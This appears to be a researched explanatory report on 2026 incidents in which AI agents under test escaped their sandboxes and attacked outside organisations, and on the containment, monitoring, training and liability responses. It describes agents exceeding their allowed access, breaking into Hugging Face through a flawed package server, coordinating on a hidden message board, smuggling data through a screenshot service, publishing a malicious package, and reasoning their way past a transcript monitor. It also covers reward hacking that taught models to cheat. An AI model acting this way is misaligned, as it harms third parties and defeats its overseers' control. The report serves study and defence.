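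OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting their message board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without attacking anyone. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable, so its conclusion about the motive is less certain than its count of the messages.

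OpenAI had several early warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after Artifactory stopped working under the load, responders discovered that agents had administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, blocked the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to exchange messages.

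Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents running on a model the company could not identify. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attackers' commands, so it used a freely available model on its own machines. The attacking agents had run without such filters.

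OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. It connected the break-in with its own agents on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its internal systems. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

### The cases compared

| Case | Intended network access | Actual route | Local rule broken | Who was harmed | Who noticed, and when |
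|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests, July | open internet | direct connection | none | people whom the agents tried to deceive; no lasting harm found | AISI, 28 July |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal, June | web access for research | the portal's website | none reported | Australian government | OpenAI, which disclosed it months later |
| OpenAI's agents on wikis and other sites, from May | web access for research | ordinary web requests | none reported | site owners and people whose keys the agents used | outside researchers, by September |
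| Anthropic's October disclosure | live web access | ordinary web requests, link shorteners | limits of the fetching tool, in some cases | website owners, including US agencies; minimal impact | Anthropic, published 9 October |
| Anthropic's four incidents, from January | none | connection left open by mistake | no technical rule | a security company and several other organisations | Anthropic, July and August |
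| Meta, Google and OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | none | connection left open by mistake | no technical rule reported | five organisations | Google knew by July; Meta and OpenAI disclosed theirs in August |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | packages only | flawed package server | network block and limits on administrator rights | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and users whose credentials the agents took | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 20 July |

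A permission system usually fails to protect outside machines because it has no entries for them, grants outgoing connections as an ordinary right, cannot determine a connection's purpose, and lets a compromised program keep its rights. The malicious package is an extreme example of the missing entries. Mythos 5 uploaded it to PyPI without any information that the security company existed, and the company's scanner then downloaded it. Even an access matrix with a correct entry for every machine in the world would have allowed the upload if PyPI was a permitted destination, as it is for many programmers' agents.

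The testers had good reasons to grant the permissions that the agents misused. AISI's agents needed to download tools, and OpenAI's needed packages. A check on connections could not have distinguished a helpful pull request from a malicious one, which the maintainer on GitHub could do only by reading the code. It also could not have distinguished a genuine visa application from one submitted by an agent.

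A compromised program keeps its rights, which explains what happened to the machines the agents attacked. Artifactory could still reach the internet after the agents gained control of it, and Hugging Face's workers still had access to the company's secrets. This explains less about the agents themselves, because no intruder had taken them over. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, pointed out that agents in separate sandboxes had also changed each other's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared package store. He argued that if personal assistants did the same through email or shared documents, they would have the ingredients of a worm.

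The Hugging Face attack is also the clearest exception to the usual pattern, because the agents had to break several local rules before they could reach anyone outside. OpenAI could have made the attack harder with ordinary security measures, such as fixing flaws and giving each test its own credentials. Most of the other cases involved no local rule to strengthen.

A correct network block would have prevented every break-in from Irregular's tests. Anthropic says this is true of its own four incidents. To prevent the Hugging Face attack, the block would also have had to cover the package server. OpenAI could have loaded the necessary packages in advance, or used a separate firewall to let the server contact only the public registries. The firewall would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but they might still have misused the registries.

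Blocking is less useful where the task requires the internet. AISI could have used an allowlist containing GitHub and a few sources of tools. That would have stopped the Tor traffic and the files that the agent sent to maintainers, but not the malicious pull request. Limiting the research agents to requests that only read pages would have prevented most form submissions. It would not have prevented the flood of requests to Vanderbilt's news page, and perhaps not the reading of non-public Medicare files.

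### Operational failure or misaligned models

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. The company had told Claude there was no internet access, and security exercises often include realistic details. On this view, it was arguably reasonable for Claude to treat a real company as part of the simulation.

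On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, admitting that it had relied too heavily on Claude's own statements about what it believed. After further analysis, it identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Most of the evidence comes from the run in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package.

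Early in that run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. To test whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run without the preceding transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly said that the output pointed to a real system in about 1 percent of its actions, described the output as part of the simulation in 72 percent, and ignored the question in 27 percent.

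The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers asked the copies directly and nobody asked the model during the run. That difference could explain the 27 percent, but not the 72 percent, where the model raised the question itself and usually gave an answer the copies would have rejected.

The researchers also restarted the model many times from earlier points in the run, with changes to its input. At the point just before it committed to the package plan, they added evidence that the systems were real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. This suggests that a false belief that the systems were not real was not the main cause of the behaviour.

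An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22 percent of continuations the model still looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Reminders of the rules worked only briefly. When the researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90 percent of continuations. When it had taken three more turns since the message, it stopped in 40 percent. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues what it is doing mainly because it has already started. An instruction given once at the start of a run of nearly 1,900 actions may therefore offer little protection.

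Soon after the model settled on the package plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88 percent of its answers to questions. By the time it published the package, the share was close to zero. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that the operators would not read its answer, in 27 percent of cases compared with 13 percent.

These experiments have weaknesses. The model's answers depended on how the researchers phrased their questions, other AI models graded most of the results, and some continuations began from transcripts that already contained misconduct. The resampling results are harder to dismiss than the model's answers because they do not depend on the model describing itself accurately.

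The other two models Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned this. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The research model stopped on its own, and in July Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when the researchers reran that part of the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Google's account of Gemini stopping three times may deserve similar caution, since a few instances are weak evidence that a model stops reliably.

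Outside experts emphasised different problems. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to talk of agents "going rogue" because it obscures the decisions of the people who equipped them. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried by the models. He argued that similar behaviour had appeared at several developers despite their enormous financial incentives to prevent it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the cases involved different failures but had one in common: "they weren't being monitored."

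Mitchell's point explains why the agents attacked something, and the open connections explain how they could reach outside organisations. Neither explains why Mythos 5 took over a thousand actions to get an account on a registry that it had good reason to consider real. Misunderstanding explains even less in the Hugging Face case, because METR found that some agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

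Impossible or apparently impossible tasks help to explain several of the cases. Opus 4.7 and the research model had both failed to reach their practice targets. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although in other runs agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the collection but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

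OpenAI also traced the attack partly to how it had trained the main model behind it. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and the agents had sometimes completed them by cheating. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it exploited a flaw to copy the original, submitted the copy and received the reward. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of surrounding systems became more common during one training run. That supports Hobbhahn's view more than Mitchell's, since a model can learn such habits without anyone asking it to hack.

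### How far the cases can be generalised

Most of these agents were instructed to attack something, and they worked without the filters and monitoring that protect public products. Many also worked for a very long time; the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI has seen no clear indication of it outside testing. The Medicare portal and the websites in Anthropic's October disclosure are partial exceptions, which show that agents on ordinary tasks may also ignore other people's restrictions, though the harm was mostly smaller.

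Nobody can yet reliably calculate how often an agent will attack an outside organisation when it has the opportunity and a task it cannot finish. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven of the more than 141,000 runs it searched, but many of the other runs may have had no working internet connection or no reason to look for one. AISI's figure of 10 in 122 comes from a setting that made misconduct unusually easy.

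The count of incidents is also uncertain, because it depends on who has looked and how thoroughly. Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in because it left out a set of transcripts from sessions that also turned out to have had internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

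## Containment, training and liability after the 2026 attacks

The organisations behind the 2026 cases first restricted their agents' network access, because an agent that cannot send anything to an outside machine cannot attack one. OpenAI and Anthropic also changed how they monitor and train their models, and lawmakers in Washington and Brussels began to consider who should be liable when an agent still escapes containment.

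### Closing the indirect paths

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet access. OpenAI concluded that this restriction "proved insufficient" because the agents could reach shared services, cloud systems and private network links that had wider access than the agents themselves.

An indirect path may not need a software flaw. In May, OpenAI let agents on an unrelated task view websites through a cache, a service that fetches pages on their behalf. The agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that people had exposed on the web, used them to create a project on Hugging Face, and set up a small program on its machines that forwarded web requests. During the July attack, another agent gave a public screenshot service a web address with a program inside it. The service's browser ran the program, which fetched data from other sites and displayed it, and the agent read the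 data from the screenshot.

Lampson's rule requires a system to confine any untrusted program that a confined program calls, which would have covered the package server. OpenAI's new design comes close to that rule. Agents doing high-risk work run inside virtual machines and may not reach the internet directly or through another service, apart from a cache that some tasks need. Separate sets of network controls surround the sandbox and the whole cluster. Neither the agents nor a service they have taken over should be able to change these controls. OpenAI also removed the package server from this research environment.

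The two sets of controls help most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of getting past each. If the failures are independent, its chance of getting past both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If both sets rely on the same package server, one flaw in it defeats both, and the chance stays near 5 percent.

Even a 0.25 percent chance of escape per agent may be too high when many agents try. With 1,200 agents, about the number on OpenAI's message board, the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.9975¹²⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they are not, since copies of one model tend to try the same things. But the agents at OpenAI also told one another what worked.

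Ajeya Cotra of METR, an outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing only on securing test environments was a "losing battle". She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look hard for holes. Her argument applies better to agents that must have access to some services than to Irregular's exercises, where the agents found an open connection and had no barrier to defeat. Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run its unreleased models without the usual filters against hacking.

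### The price of isolation

AISI, which had opened its test network on purpose, now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is also adding the finer controls it already used in other evaluations to its simulated networks. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admitted that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved.

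A sealed test can understate what a model could do for a real attacker, who can download tools and look up newly published flaws. A developer might then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. AISI hopes that fine-grained controls will preserve most of the realism.

Isolating an agent can also accidentally make its task impossible. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet exercise that depended on files stored on Google Drive, which the agent could not reach. The agent looked for another way to get the files and tried unsuccessfully to make the package server fetch outside material. In doing so, it left a file on the server, and within days other agents were leaving notes there for one another. Impossible tasks seem to have encouraged several of the later attacks, so a developer that cuts off the network also needs to check that agents can still do their work, and AISI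 has added such checks.

Isolation is hardly an option for agents whose job is to use the web. Anthropic's suspension of live web access in October would have prevented the website cases that arose in its internal evaluations, but a customer who wants an agent to compare train fares cannot cut off that access.

### A checker beside every agent

If an agent must have access, another program could examine each thing it does with that access. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, propose placing such a program, called a sidecar, beside every agent. It would work as follows:

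1. The sidecar intercepts each outward action, such as a web request, a tool call or a message to another agent.
2. A classifier decides whether fixed rules can settle the matter. These rules cover permitted tools and destinations, and how often the agent may use them.
3. If they cannot, a "semantic engine" considers the context: how sensitive the data are, how risky the action is, what the user wanted, and what the agent has done recently.
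4. The sidecar allows the action, removes part of it, refuses it or asks the user.

The company's policies come from a separate system that the agents cannot reach. Injected text might therefore mislead an agent without changing the rules that bind it.

The policies in the proposal mostly concern leaks. Tran and colleagues build on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a medical detail may go to a health app but not to a restaurant's booking service. The package that Mythos 5 published would largely pass this test, because it was harmful without revealing anyone's secrets.

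To recognise harm to a stranger, the sidecar would need other knowledge:

| Case | What the sidecar would see | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Vanderbilt's news page | one more request for a public page | how many requests the agents had already sent |
| Hugging Face users' exposed tokens | a request with a working token | whether the token's owner had given it to the agent |
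| Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | an attack on a live website | whether the website belonged to the exercise |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | an upload of new software | what the software does and who might install it |
| The Medicare portal | a request for files | which files the government meant to publish |

Fixed rules could handle the first two cases. A company can cap the number of requests and forbid its agents to use any credential it did not issue, provided the sidecar can read the encrypted traffic. The credential rule would also have stopped the Gemini break-ins that relied on credentials from a public repository. In the Opus 4.7 case, the tester could have supplied a list of the machines in the exercise, though the firewall could have enforced the same list. The sidecar could have blocked the PyPI upload without understanding the code, because an attack on one practice machine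 does not obviously require publishing software. The Medicare files are the hardest case, since only the portal's owner knew which of them were public.

Tran and colleagues draw on the traffic validation architecture, a 2005 proposal against flooding that required a sender to get the receiver's permission. The network discarded traffic that lacked it. The 2026 proposal also requires a permit, but the agent's own company issues it. If the target belongs to someone outside the company, that owner's refusal counts only if the company has written it into its policies.

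Tran and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. An attacker may manipulate the context that an agent supplies so that the semantic engine approves something it should refuse. The sidecar also cannot track what an outside service does with a request, as when the screenshot service ran an agent's program. They propose a design but do not measure how often such an engine would be correct.

### Alarms before the harm

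Monitoring can limit the damage if someone learns of an attack early enough to stop it. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents first reached the public internet three days before the breach, so pausing them then could have prevented it.

OpenAI had received warnings in time even without the new system, but staff let the test continue after one of them, the alarm of 27 June. Under the new procedure, OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

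Anthropic replayed three of its four incidents to test its own monitors. New monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Auto mode, the reviewing model in Claude Code, would have stopped two of the three attacks. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the most serious one, because Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor also treated the situation as one. Both companies tested their monitors on attacks they had already studied, which is easier than catching a new kind.

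### An agent that can refuse

Unlike a hijacked web server, which sends whatever its intruder tells it to, an agent can read a notice that forbids access and stop. This gives the target's owner a new way to object. Anthropic's researchers reran Opus 4.7 from points during its attack on the real company. Without changes, the model continued to act against the company's site in about 69 percent of reruns. When the researchers added a notice to the site's output saying access was not permitted, the share fell to 23 percent, and in most of those reruns the model only read data. A firm prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero. An old domain registration showing that the company was real made almost no difference.

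These results come from one model in one situation, and Mythos 5 was harder to restrain because reminders of the rules worked only briefly. But the results suggest that operators neglected a simple precaution. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope, and AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone.

OpenAI also ran models on ExploitGym with the software that its Codex customers get and the same standing instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1 percent of its former level. This reduction is relative, so if agents had previously attacked such systems in 20 percent of runs, they could still do so in up to 0.2 percent, or 200 of every 100,000 runs. OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the test does not separate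 their effects.

Anthropic built simulated versions of the year's attacks to learn how newer models would behave. In the main simulation, the model had to find a flag that it could reach only by leaving the permitted systems. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. A second set of tasks tested whether models would try to leave their sandbox during ordinary programming work.

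| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, its newest models in the comparison, did much better than Mythos 5. But they did worse in the hacking exercise than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both of which had attacked real companies. Mythos 5 looks more like an exception than a stage in a steady improvement.

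The rates could be too high or too low for real settings. Another AI model ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that the systems or the people were fake, so it might not attack a real company. However, Mythos 5 made the same claim on the real internet and was wrong. The models also rank quite differently from one column of the table to another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs, so a rate from one simulation does not even predict the rate in another.

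None of the eight models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but Anthropic had told them that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count, which removed much of the reason to try. However, a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked it in 38 percent of runs. That fits OpenAI's account of how its own agents came to behave this way.

Training can also teach a model to give up when a legitimate obstacle makes a task impossible. Anthropic has exercises that reward the model only if it accepts failure in such cases. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises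 a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers scored how much models twisted evidence to justify their actions, from 1 (best) to 10. A half-trained Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2. Further training with more of these exercises lowered the score to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the version Anthropic released.

Training a model to refuse harmful tasks does not stop an attacker who uses a different model, or who removes the training from a model that anyone can download. It also does not guarantee that the model will refuse a harmful task that someone presents as legitimate, as the 2025 spying campaign showed.

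### The European research exemption

The choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 resembles the incentive problem Anderson described. The developer and its customers gained from a more usable model, while outsiders bore part of the risk. A law can shift that risk back to the developer through fines or lawsuits by victims.

The European Commission can already fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this as the first test of enforcement under the EU's AI Act. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

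The AI Act exempts research, and the attacks happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the act applied to the attacks. The exemption seems most likely to apply to the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Bloomberg's sources suggested avoiding the exemption by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

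A reasonable argument for the exemption is that a laboratory should be able to study a dangerous model without meeting the rules for a finished product. That argument is weaker once the research affects people outside the laboratory. Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not the model was on sale. But the Commission has to apply the act as written, and a court might find that the exemption covers these tests.

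A fine would not compensate Hugging Face for its losses. The EU had considered a separate AI Liability Directive to help people claim damages, but the Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law and a growing debate over who is responsible for harm during testing.

### American proposals to make developers pay

Three members of the US House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, are drafting the SAFE AI Act. One of them, Sara Jacobs, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI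 bills yet*, 2026). It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release, which would avoid the gap that the European exemption may create. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations to check models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but that alone would do little about attacks a model makes during testing. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

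These drafts address people whom an earlier proposal largely overlooked. Senator Josh Hawley presented his AI LEAD Act of 2025 as a way for parents and other consumers to sue over harmful AI products, but Hugging Face had not bought or used the model that attacked it. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that Hawley's legislation would set back American AI and the economy, and critics could make the same objection to the newer drafts.

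### For and against making the operator pay

An agent's operator chooses its task, its network access and its safeguards. Hugging Face could not have closed the flaw in OpenAI's package server, and the maintainer on GitHub had no control over AISI's test. If the operator has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to spend money on precautions that mainly protect other people. Suing an AI developer should also be more practical than suing the owners of a botnet's machines, because one company ran all the agents, kept records of what they did and can afford to pay.

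The operator holds those records, however, and victims may not know they have a claim. The organisations that Anthropic reached about its first three incidents had noticed nothing, and Anthropic found the incidents only by searching its own transcripts. A company that expects to pay for every case it finds has less reason to search. The outline of the SAFE AI Act includes mandatory incident reporting, which would reduce this problem if the penalty for hiding an incident were higher than the cost of admitting it.

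Damages also depend on luck. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code from AISI's agent lost perhaps an hour's work, so a claim for actual damage would have been very small, but another reviewer might have accepted the code. A regulator can penalise the risk itself, even when little harm results. An attack on a power grid, by contrast, might cause more damage than the developer could pay for.

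A law would also have to define who counts as the operator. Irregular left the connections open, the developers supplied models without their usual filters, and in AISI's case a government body opened the network deliberately. If a customer's agent reads a malicious web page and attacks a hospital, the customer, the model's developer and whoever wrote the page have all contributed. Making the developer liable is simple and gives it a reason to train the model better, but it also gives customers less reason to limit what their agents can reach.

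Under a rule that requires only reasonable care, a court would have to decide what was reasonable in July 2026. It might excuse OpenAI for the previously unknown flaws in its package server, but it would probably be less forgiving about the warning that OpenAI's staff set aside on 27 June. Strict liability, under which the operator pays regardless of fault, avoids that dispute but also makes careful operators pay for harm they could not have prevented.

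The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework for regulating advanced models, argues that liability for severe harm would create consequences for developers who neglect their other duties. But the framework includes liability only as a single principle, and the institute thinks the hardest part is turning that principle into a workable standard.
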